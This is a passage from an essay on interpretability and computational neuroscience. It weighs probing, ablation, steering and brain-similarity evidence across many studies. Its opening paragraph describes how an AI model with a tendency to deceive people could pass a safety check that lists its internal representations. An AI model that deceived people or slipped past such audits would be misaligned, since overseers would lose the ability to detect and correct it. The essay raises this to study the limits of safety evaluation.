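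The example is more damaging to the hope that researchers could show that an AI model is safe by listing everything it represents and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous. A model might pass this check and still tend to deceive people, if the tendency resulted from many states that are harmless on their own. Failing to find a "deception" state would not prove that the tendency was tacit, because the model might represent it in a format that the researchers' tools cannot read.

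## Whether the criteria disagree in real networks

Units A and B differ only because the example was designed that way. In a trained network, most of the information that a probe can read might also affect what the network does. If so, a probe would usually be enough, and the choice of criterion would matter little. Several groups have tested this by applying two or more criteria to the same states.

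### Selective units

The early results date from 2018 to 2021 and concern networks that are small by today's standards. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are also the ones that a network most needs. They scored each unit's selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

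where μ₁ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ₂ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that fires for only one class scores 1, and a unit that fires equally for all of them scores 0. Then they set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted a unit's importance. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information. They also found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

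Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. One unit in their network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will always look worse than the average, partly by chance, but the classes that lost the most accuracy generally matched what the unit responds to. The more selective units did matter more when measured by the accuracy lost on the worst-affected class.

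Both groups had sound results, but they were explaining different things. The bed unit helps explain why the network recognises bedrooms, but it explains almost nothing about the network's overall accuracy.

Neither experiment shows whether a network needs selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating single units can't answer this and can mislead when several units do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. The networks did not need it and sometimes did better with less of it. So a selective unit can matter in one network even though another network could do the same task without one.

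### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for information that a network could not have used for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer.

A probe could still read tense from the trained networks. For a simple network that adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for three more complex networks, and for whether subjects and objects were singular.

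But these networks started with word vectors already trained on other text, where tense may well have been useful. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 63%. Much of the unneeded information therefore came from training on a different task. Anyone who thinks that a state's content depends on its function would have to decide which training determines that function, as they would for language models trained in several stages.

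An artificial task removed this complication. The network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" far more often than chance, even though it was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks kept less of this information, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant details partly because they have spare capacity.

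### Removing what a probe can find

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative null-space projection to remove properties that probes could detect in BERT's last layer, then measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, the model predicted the correct word about 94% of the time.

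| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest answer) | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

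A probe can detect both parts of speech and phrase boundaries in the model's representations, but the intervention suggests that the model uses parts of speech and not phrase boundaries. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no relationship to importance, though six properties are too few to settle much.

In this test, the input included the word the model had to predict, so the task was easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, the model had to rely on the context and was right 57.7% of the time. Removing the starts of phrases then lowered accuracy to 56.9%, and removing the ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than the random removals did. Removing phrase boundaries from certain middle layers did more harm. The last layer probably still carries information about phrases, but the model has mostly finished using that information by then.

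The method had a larger problem with detailed properties. To erase 41 kinds of grammatical relation, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 directions in the model's states. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with the original method and with two more precise ones. One of these, mean projection, removes a single direction for each class, the difference between that class's average state and the average of all the others.

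| Property | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, 41 types | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so the damage can't be attributed to losing grammatical information. With mean projection, removing each property did more harm than the random control. The model therefore does use this information, but much less depends on it than the 2020 results had suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries, but those tests are less open to the same criticism because the original method removed only 36 and 22 directions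 in them.

### Losses on paper

Researchers have recently asked the same question about larger models and more abstract properties. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the distinction between paper and realised losses. A loss is "on paper" while the bet or investment is still open, and "realised" once the money has changed hands. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, because they might still win the money back, and less after a realised one.

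Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already realised, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Using 756 pairs, they subtracted the average activation for open outcomes from the average for realised ones to get a direction. In another 756 pairs, the realised version lay further along this direction 91% of the time. In 324 pairs that went on to ask for a bet or an investment, the figure was 81%.

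They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a stake from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. They tried four strengths towards "realised" and one towards "on paper". At every strength, the median change in both answers was zero. The average stake rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "realised", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered towards "on paper".

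The study also found a misleading correlation that looks like evidence that the model uses the direction. Prompts one standard deviation further along the direction had stakes 84 francs higher. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the prompt's topic, the sums involved and similar details, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

### What belongs to what

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as "Tokyo is in Japan" and "a dolphin is a cetacean". They tested two Llama models and two Qwen models on five subjects, using only facts that the models already got right.

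For each category, such as "in Japan", they estimated a direction in the model's states. They used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from its state for "Tokyo" to its later state for "Japan", then ran the map backwards. Their decoding score is how often the direction closest to an item's state belongs to the right category. For the steering score, they subtracted the true category's direction, added another category's, and counted how often the model then gave the new category a higher probability than the true one.

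| Subject | Llama 3.2 3B, decoding | Llama 3.2 3B, steering | Qwen3 14B, decoding | Qwen3 14B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The two scores measure different things, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.12 for organisms means little by itself. Comparing models is more informative. Averaged over the five subjects, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar decoding scores, at 0.78 and 0.76, but steering succeeded 30% of the time in Qwen and 49% in Llama. There was no reason to expect this difference from the decoding scores alone.

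The Llama results are also among the clearest cases where readability and control agree. In Llama 3.1 8B, changes along the estimated directions succeeded 56% of the time on a larger set of facts, while random changes of the same size succeeded 0.14% of the time. Some edits had sensible further effects. After the researchers moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. But when they tried to move places to another continent in this way, the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in only 30%, so the model was evidently not working out the country first and then the continent from it.

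Directions also transferred better for decoding than for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map estimated from one subject often decoded another, but steering with it was much less effective and almost never worked for some pairs of subjects. So a probe that works in many settings may be no closer to what the model uses.

### A robot's progress

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often conflate when they say that a model represents a property.

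- **Weak decodability.** A linear probe can read the property on new examples of the kind it was trained on.
- **Strong decodability.** The same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer when someone changes the inputs that the property depends on.
- **Steerability.** Changing the state so that the probe reads a different value makes the model act as it would if that value were true.

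For a probe that reads the value *w*·*z* + *b* from a state *z*, the change that raises the reading by Δ is

*z*′ = *z* + (Δ / *w*·*w*) *w*.

They applied these tests to π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images, the robot's own position and a written instruction. The property they tested was progress through a task, measured as the fraction of time remaining. A probe on the first layer of the language part of the model accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. But when the researchers changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" while the robot went on handling the pear, the probe's reading barely changed, even though a robot moving the wrong fruit is making no progress. Progress was therefore only weakly decodable.

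A second probe, on a later layer, did react to the changed instruction after the researchers trained it to read "no progress" on examples with swapped instructions. It accounted for only 33% of the variation in ordinary progress. So progress is strongly decodable, though not precisely. Steering failed when the researchers changed the first layer so that the probe there would read 20% more progress. The readings from probes on later layers did not change, and the robot's movements did not become more like those from later in the task.

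The steering test used the first-layer probe, which had already failed the test of strong decodability, so the study doesn't identify a single direction that is strongly decodable and has no effect. But one of its smaller experiments shows that a network can contain readable information that it doesn't use. After the instruction changed, the robot still reached for the original object in all ten attempts, even though the later layer carried information about the new instruction.

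The first-layer probe was still useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues used it to raise an alarm when progress stalled, for example because the camera image had become blurred. On kinds of disturbance that the competing detectors had not trained on, it scored 0.96 per attempt, compared with 0.89 for the best competitor and 0.5 for guessing. They also cite Buurmeijer and colleagues, who could both read and steer the actions and physical states of robot-control models, so the failure with progress does not extend to every property.

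### Changes during training

The criteria can also diverge over time. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties, such as part of speech, through the training of two Pythia models. At each stage they used probes to find the few directions that carry a property, then measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along those directions.

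If a property takes up *k* directions out of *d*, a random set of *k* directions would on average account for *k*/*d* of the total sensitivity. The measure compares the property's actual share π with this:

log₂ (π / (*k*/*d*)).

For example, 4 directions out of 1,000 should account for 0.4% of the sensitivity. If they account for 3.2%, the score is log₂ 8 = 3. Wang and colleagues also subtract the score for a control task with random labels.

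Probes usually became more accurate throughout training, but sensitivity often did not keep increasing. In the larger model, sensitivity for part of speech and several other properties peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000 and then declined, although it stayed above the control. Sensitivity first peaked before the probe improved fastest for 9 of the 12 properties in the larger model and 11 in the smaller one.

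This suggests that training pushes a model hardest to organise a property before a probe can read it well, but it doesn't show that the model later stops using the property. Once a model handles part of speech reliably, small changes might barely affect its errors, even though removing the property altogether would greatly increase them.

### A chip that people designed

In all these studies, nobody independently knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers designed the chip, so we know how it works. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

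They compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel that the chip had most recently sent to the screen. Some transistors had clear tuning curves, much like those of neurons in the visual system. But no transistor's function is to represent brightness, and each affects a pixel's brightness only through a long, indirect route, so the tuning revealed almost nothing about what the transistors do.

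They also removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 had no effect on whether the games ran, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, and one game happens to depend on an operation that the others don't need. A neuroscientist who interpreted this result as they would a brain lesion might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

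The lesion experiments correctly identified transistors that Donkey Kong needs, but they didn't show what those transistors contribute or how the chip is organised into parts that fetch instructions, store numbers and do arithmetic. This supports the view that a causal effect explains little until we know the mechanism around it. A critic can reply that the experiments were unusually crude. Someone who checked the results of additions inside the chip, as the advice of Hu and colleagues implies, would have had a much better chance of finding the adder, but would first have needed to suspect that there was one.

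### Features in random networks

A random network provides another kind of known answer. It has learned nothing, so training can't have produced anything a method finds in it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. Researchers often use an automatic test to judge the features these tools find. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about cooking". It then uses the description to judge whether the right words are marked in other passages. If it judges correctly, the feature counts as interpretable.

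Heap and colleagues ran the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, even when the researchers also randomised the vectors that represent the input words. Scores fell close to chance only when they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed the input.

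The likely reason sparse autoencoders find understandable features in random networks is that these networks still pass on much of their input. If the word "cooking" always produces the same activations, a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for it, and a description of that feature will be accurate. The feature is understandable and carries information about the input, but it can't help explain how the model predicts text well, because a random model doesn't predict text well.

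Heap and colleagues mention two earlier studies with a different result. Bricken and colleagues found that the automatic scores did differ between trained and random models, but their models had only one layer, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in the smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be a special case because individual words are rare and already meaningful, while a useful idea in chess need not be rare.

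The usual scores don't capture one difference between the random copies and the trained models. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one word or very few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The results show that a high score is weak evidence of learning unless researchers also report the score for a random network, which is easy to obtain. They don't show that features in trained models are illusions.

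### An unused state or the wrong direction

Steering failed in Gemma, in Qwen3 14B on most subjects, and in the robot-control model. Each failure has at least two possible explanations. The network may not use the property for that behaviour, or it may use the property in a form that the researchers didn't change.

The second could easily happen. If a probe for redness puts all its weight on A, as in the earlier case, steering along the probe's direction would not change the agent's behaviour, even though the agent uses colour through B.

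Walsh and Barkett favour the first explanation for Gemma. One of their arguments is unconvincing. They argue that the steering can't have been too weak, because steering the other way would then have had the opposite effect, but a push that is too weak in one direction is probably too weak in the other. Better evidence comes from a side experiment in which the model had to say whether an outcome was realised or still on paper. It was right only 52% of the time, although the direction put 81% of the same pairs in the right order. Comparing two prompts is easier than judging one, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. But if Gemma can hardly use the distinction when asked about it directly, it may well not use it to choose a bet.

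For Qwen3 14B, the second explanation is a serious possibility. Sakata and colleagues also tried directions from an ordinary linear classifier in Llama 3.1 8B, and that change alone lowered the steering success rate from 56% to 35%. A still better way of choosing directions might raise Qwen's low scores. In the robot-control model, the effect of the change disappeared by the next layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether later layers use progress.

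Walsh and Barkett suggest trying more layers or changing several at once, as do Bhardwaj and colleagues. If that worked, it would show that the first attempt was in the wrong place. If it failed, the question would remain open, because the direction could be wrong in every layer.

A more decisive experiment would first check that the behaviour depends on the property at all. Walsh and Barkett's main betting results combine 25 models, so they don't by themselves establish that Gemma bets differently after a realised loss. If Gemma doesn't, steering has no difference in betting to reproduce.

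If it does, the next step is to take two prompts that differ only in this property, with states *h*₁ and *h*₂ at some layer and word. Let *v* be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The difference between the states splits into a part along *v* and a remainder *r*:

*h*₂ − *h*₁ = (*v*·(*h*₂ − *h*₁)) *v* + *r*.

Researchers can add the whole difference, or just one of its two parts, to *h*₁ and see which additions make the model behave as it does on the second prompt.

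| What changes the behaviour | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The part along *v* | The network uses this direction, and the original steering had the wrong strength or place |
| Only the remainder | The network uses the property in another form, so the researchers steered the wrong direction |
| Only both parts together | The network combines the two, or needs a larger change than either part makes |
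| Not even the whole difference | The behaviour doesn't depend on the state at this layer and word |

In the apple agent, A and B are (0, 0) for an apple that isn't red and (1, 1) for a red one, and *v* is (1, 0). Adding the part along *v* gives (1, 0), and the agent moves on. Adding the remainder gives (0, 1), and the agent eats. The experiment correctly shows that colour matters and that the probe found the wrong unit.

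The replacement has to cover only one word or a few at a time, because replacing the states of every word in a layer makes the model continue as it would have on the second prompt, which tests nothing. A negative result for one word may mean only that the information is somewhere else, or that a later layer has compensated, so researchers would need to repeat the test across words and layers. The remainder can also contain other differences between the prompts, such as their wording, and averaging over many differently worded pairs would help. The part along *v* might also work only because *v* overlaps with some other direction that the network uses, as happens with parasite features. To rule this out, researchers could remove the part along *v* from the model's states on ordinary prompts and check whether Gemma's bets after realised and paper losses become more alike.

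## Whether resemblance to brain activity makes a model's representation explanatory

Neuroscientists also use neural networks as models of the brain. They often defend such a model by showing that its internal states match brain recordings from people or animals doing the same task. The model is then meant to explain something about the brain, such as how a monkey recognises an apple, rather than its own behaviour.

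A match of this kind is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a unit and a neuron do the same thing. Suppose a monkey looks at the same 100 apples as our agent, and one of its neurons fires for the red ones. Units A and B both match that neuron perfectly, but if silencing the neuron stops the monkey from eating, only B is a good model of what the neuron does. Still, a detailed match across thousands of pictures and neurons is less likely to happen by chance than a match with one neuron, so resemblance may be better evidence in real studies than in this example.

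### Two measures of resemblance

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's states. The researcher gives a network and a person the same input, such as a story, and records both. A regression then finds the weights *w* that bring a weighted sum of the network's states *h*,

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

as close as possible to the activity at one place in the brain. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual activity on new inputs. The method works like a linear probe, except that it reads brain activity from the network's states instead of a property such as part of speech.

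In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) used recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They fitted separate weights to predict blood oxygen in each of roughly 90,000 small cubes of brain tissue per person. Because blood oxygen changes more slowly than neurons fire, they based each prediction on the network's states two, four, six and eight seconds earlier.

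Representational similarity analysis compares distances between states to measure whether stimuli that produce similar states in one system also produce similar states in another. Suppose we show three pictures to a network with two units and record three neurons in an animal that sees the same pictures.

| Picture | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (5, 5, 8) |
| Dog | (0, 3) | (5, 5, 3) |
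| Car | (4, 3) | (1, 1, 1) |

We can't compare these states directly, because there are two units and three neurons. But we can calculate the distance between each pair of pictures within each system. The cat and the car are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart in the network and √(4² + 4² + 7²) = 9 apart in the brain.

| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 5 |
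| Dog and car | 4 | 6 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 9 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances. The pairs are in the same order in both, so the rank correlation is 1, while the ordinary correlation is 0.96. If the cat and the car were black and the dog white, a network that grouped pictures by colour might put the cat nearest to the car and farthest from the dog, which would give a rank correlation of −1. Three pairs have only six possible orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Real studies therefore need many more stimuli.

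Regression and representational similarity analysis can disagree about how well a network matches a brain area. If ten of a network's 1,000 units match the area and the rest vary with something else, a regression can give the other 990 a weight of zero and score well. Representational similarity analysis may give a low score because it uses distances between activity patterns across all 1,000 units.

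### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

A model can predict a system's behaviour well without working the way the system does. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, therefore hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism that produces it, and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the parts.

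Some philosophers think this mapping requirement is too strict. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) describes a mathematical model that seems to explain without such a mapping. It is a "minimal model", which leaves out most details and explains what systems with different details have in common. In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) also discusses work in computational neuroscience that doesn't fit the requirement well.

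Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, broadly accept the requirement and argue that some neural networks meet it. A common objection is that artificial units leave out too much, including the individual spikes that neurons send. Cao and Yamins reply that experimenters leave out much of the same detail when they record average firing rates, and that no two brains are alike in every detail. They therefore propose two tests for which details a model can safely omit.

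The model must be "runnable", meaning that it performs the task on new inputs of the kind the brain receives. A diagram with one box for each visual area fails this requirement because it can't recognise anything.

The map from a model to a brain must also be the same kind as the map from one animal's brain to another's. In the higher visual areas V4 and IT, weighted sums of one monkey's neural responses predict another's fairly well, though individual neurons don't match one to one. By this measure, V4 in one monkey is much more like V4 in another than like IT in the same monkey. So for these areas, researchers may use weighted sums to map a model onto a brain, but nothing more powerful.

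The question of which maps to allow was a serious problem for causal abstraction. This answer to it is promising because it depends on measurements of animals, not on a researcher's preference. But Cao and Yamins acknowledge that nobody has recorded enough neurons to know whether weighted sums are the right kind of map. Weighted sums are probably too loose, since they could turn an area with many neurons that respond to faces into one with few.

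Requiring a model's parts to correspond to parts of the system it models excludes some accurate models. A seven-layer network can imitate how a single neuron in the cortex responds to its inputs, but its layers don't correspond to any parts of the cell. Networks that predict the shapes of proteins also fail this requirement.

The best positive case is a type of network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its early layers best match early visual areas, its middle layers match V4 and its late layers match IT, although it was not trained on brain data. For IT, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.7, which is about half the variance. According to unpublished work that Cao and Yamins cite, one monkey's activity predicts another's with a correlation of only about 0.8, so the network is closer to the limit than it first appears. They put the figure adjusted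 for this limit at 87% of the variance, though dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.875, or 77% of the variance. The network also predicted IT better than a model given each object's correct category, so the match is not due only to both systems separating objects by category.

These results are impressive, but they mostly test whether the model's variables correspond to the brain's. The order of the layers is some evidence about causal relations, because V4 sends signals to IT, but otherwise recordings of responses to pictures can't show whether the model's dependencies match the brain's. Cao and Yamins also defend the network as a whole as an explanation, and don't expect its intermediate steps to have simple interpretations. If they are right, a network could explain how monkeys recognise objects even though nobody can say what any particular unit represents.

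### The NeuroAI Turing Test

In Alan Turing's test, people try to distinguish a machine's answers from a person's. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a version that covers internal states as well as behaviour. A model passes if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another.

The researcher first chooses a measure of difference, such as one based on an encoding model or representational similarity analysis. They then calculate the difference between each pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the two sets of differences and the model's differences aren't systematically larger.

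Researchers can use the consistency between animals to judge when a model is as close to the brain as they can reasonably ask. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of this consistency in monkey inferior temporal cortex and nearly 90% in mouse visual cortex. In a frontal area of the monkey brain, models are still far below this level. They conclude that vision researchers need harder benchmarks more than small improvements on the existing ones.

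Testing whether a model differs from animals more than they differ from each other can miss a real difference when there are few animals. With three animals, there are only three pairs of animals and three comparisons with the model. Even if the model were much further from every animal than the animals are from each other, a common rank test would give a *p*-value no lower than 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Requiring that the model's differences not be systematically larger helps, but passing is weak evidence unless researchers compare many animals. A model can also pass on one measure and fail on another.

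Resemblance to brain activity is not enough to make a network an explanation. A second monkey's brain activity would normally resemble the first's, but nobody would say that the second monkey explains how the first one sees. Researchers can take a network apart, retrain it and look at every unit, which they can't do with a monkey. That is a good reason to study a network that resembles the brain, but the explanation would then come from what they learn by studying it, not from the resemblance.

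### A model trained on human choices

The same questions arise for language models. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They tested whether the states of the resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted brain activity better than Llama's did.

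In one test, 94 people in a scanner each made 300 choices in a task where they had to choose twice in a row to reach a reward. The researchers predicted activity in each brain region from the models' states before each choice and after each result. Centaur's states predicted activity better than Llama's throughout (*p* ≤ 0.001), and the states of a traditional cognitive model predicted it much worse than either.

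In another test, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences. Averaged over layers, Centaur's correlation with activity in the brain's language areas was only 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013, *p* = 0.045). The difference was not significant in any single layer, and Binz and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

They also plotted scores for a control network with the same design as the language models but random weights. This control matters because a random network still passes on much of its input, as we saw with sparse autoencoders. Brain activity depends on the input too, so an untrained network can predict some of it. Only the part of a score above the control can be due to training.

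The comparison with Llama isolates the effect of fine-tuning, which is clear in the choice task. But Centaur had learned from people's choices in other versions of the same task, so its states probably carry more information than Llama's about what people will choose and how they respond to rewards. A person's brain activity also varies with their choices and rewards. This would be enough to make Centaur the better predictor of brain activity, even if it predicted choices in a completely different way from how the brain makes them.

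### Translating into German

Language models that are better at predicting the next word also tend to predict brain activity better. Some researchers have taken this as evidence for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what is coming and learns from its errors. Antonello and Huth tested this argument on 97 representations, mostly layers of language and translation models. They measured how well each one predicted brain activity and how well it did at three other things.

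| What the representation predicts | Correlation with predicting brain activity |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.847 |
| The states of a network that translates English into German | 0.780 |
| The other 96 representations in general | 0.864 |

By the same reasoning, the German result would suggest that people understand English by translating it into German, but none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth think all three correlations arise because some representations contain many kinds of information about language and are therefore useful for many purposes.

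Antonello and Huth also compared layers within one model. In GPT-2 Small, the twelfth and last layer was best at predicting the next word, but the ninth was best at predicting brain activity. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no further brain activity anywhere in the cortex. A supporter of predictive coding could reply that the brain predicts ideas rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth accept that this is plausible but want a version precise enough to test. They claim only to have shown that this evidence doesn't support predictive coding, not to have refuted it.

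*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that the layer that best predicts the next token is not the one that best predicts brain activity. A layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its states vary, was a better guide to how well it predicts brain activity. But *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that neither intrinsic dimension nor surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, reproduced the differences between layers in how well they predict brain activity. In its main comparison across three languages, FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, predicted brain activity at least as well as a multilingual version of BERT.

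*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that the models' main, general features, rather than idiosyncratic ones, predict brain responses. The paper interprets this as a deeper correspondence between models and brains than accuracy alone would suggest. That may be right, but Antonello and Huth's explanation would also lead us to expect this result.

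Brain activity that seems to anticipate a word may not be a prediction. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses evidence that such activity may come from the statistics of language. For example, "peanut butter and" is often followed by "jelly", so a brain that registers only the words it has already heard will still have activity that correlates with "jelly" before anyone says it. All of this is Level 1 evidence by Baker and colleagues' classification, because it shows what information model states and brain activity share but not how the brain uses it.

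### Grid cells in trained networks

Grid cells, in the brain's entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several groups trained networks to keep track of their position from their speed and direction, and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that animals have grid cells because the cells help them keep track of where they are.

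In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained thousands of networks with different designs and settings. Nearly all learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether a network developed them depended on choices that the task didn't require, such as the shape of the simulated place-cell activity that researchers trained the networks to produce. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grid patterns came more from these choices than from the task.

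Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* that an earlier theory had already correctly predicted which settings would produce grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that the theory only roughly predicted what the networks do, and that researchers had in effect inserted the grid patterns themselves.

If the theory is right, it explains why grid patterns arise in certain networks. It explains grid cells in rats only if rats' brains meet the same conditions, which a similarity score doesn't show. Feather and colleagues cite models that match activity in the rodent entorhinal cortex almost as well as one animal's activity matches another's, so a model can score very well while researchers still disagree about why its units behave as they do.

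### Neurons that predicted mistakes

Another approach is to build the known biology into a model and see what it does. MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery* describes a model that Anand Pathak, Richard Granger, Earl Miller and colleagues published in *Nature Communications*. The model has four parts, including a cortex and a striatum, and small circuits that imitate how real neurons excite and inhibit one another. One part adds randomness early in learning so that the model tries different actions. The cortex and striatum gradually suppress this randomness as the model learns.

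The team gave the model a task that macaques had done years earlier, sorting patterns of dots into two categories. The model learned at about the same uneven pace as the monkeys, and the rhythms of its cortex and striatum became more synchronised, as they do in the animals. The team had never fitted the model to recordings of brain activity. But they had revised its design to reflect known features of real brains, including how rhythms synchronise neurons, which makes the match in rhythms less surprising.

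Nobody had planned it, but the activity of about 20% of the model's neurons predicted its mistakes. When these "incongruent" neurons influenced the circuit, the model chose the wrong category. Unlike reward prediction errors, they act before the choice. According to an interview with Miller in Hodžić's *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset*, they also grew stronger as the model learned. The team then went back to the macaque recordings and found the same pattern, which they had never noticed.

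This was a successful prediction, even though the data already existed, because nobody had used the pattern to build the model. Such fruitfulness makes an explanation more credible. Some neurons would predict mistakes by chance in any large recording, just as many neurons seem to follow action values, but the increase with learning in both the model and the monkeys makes chance a less likely explanation.

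It is less clear that the model explains the monkeys' mistakes. Its parts stand for particular brain regions, types of connection and chemicals, so it comes closer than a language model to Kaplan and Craver's requirement and gives a "how possibly" explanation of where such neurons could come from. But a different circuit might also produce them, and the pattern in the recordings doesn't show that these neurons cause mistakes in monkeys. Miller's suggestion that they help a brain stay flexible in case the rules change is still a working hypothesis.

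### Matched interventions

The most direct way to test whether a model shares the brain's causal structure is to make the same change in both. Researchers would fit a map between model and brain on ordinary stimuli. They would then silence or stimulate a group of neurons in an animal, use the map to make the corresponding change in the model, and run the model to predict the animal's later brain activity and behaviour. This is the test for causal abstraction, with the brain in place of the network and the network in place of the algorithm. For the monkey that looks at apples, this test would show that A is the wrong model of the neuron.

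We could again use other animals as the standard of comparison. If stimulating the same area has somewhat different effects in two monkeys, we can't expect the model to predict the effects in either monkey perfectly.

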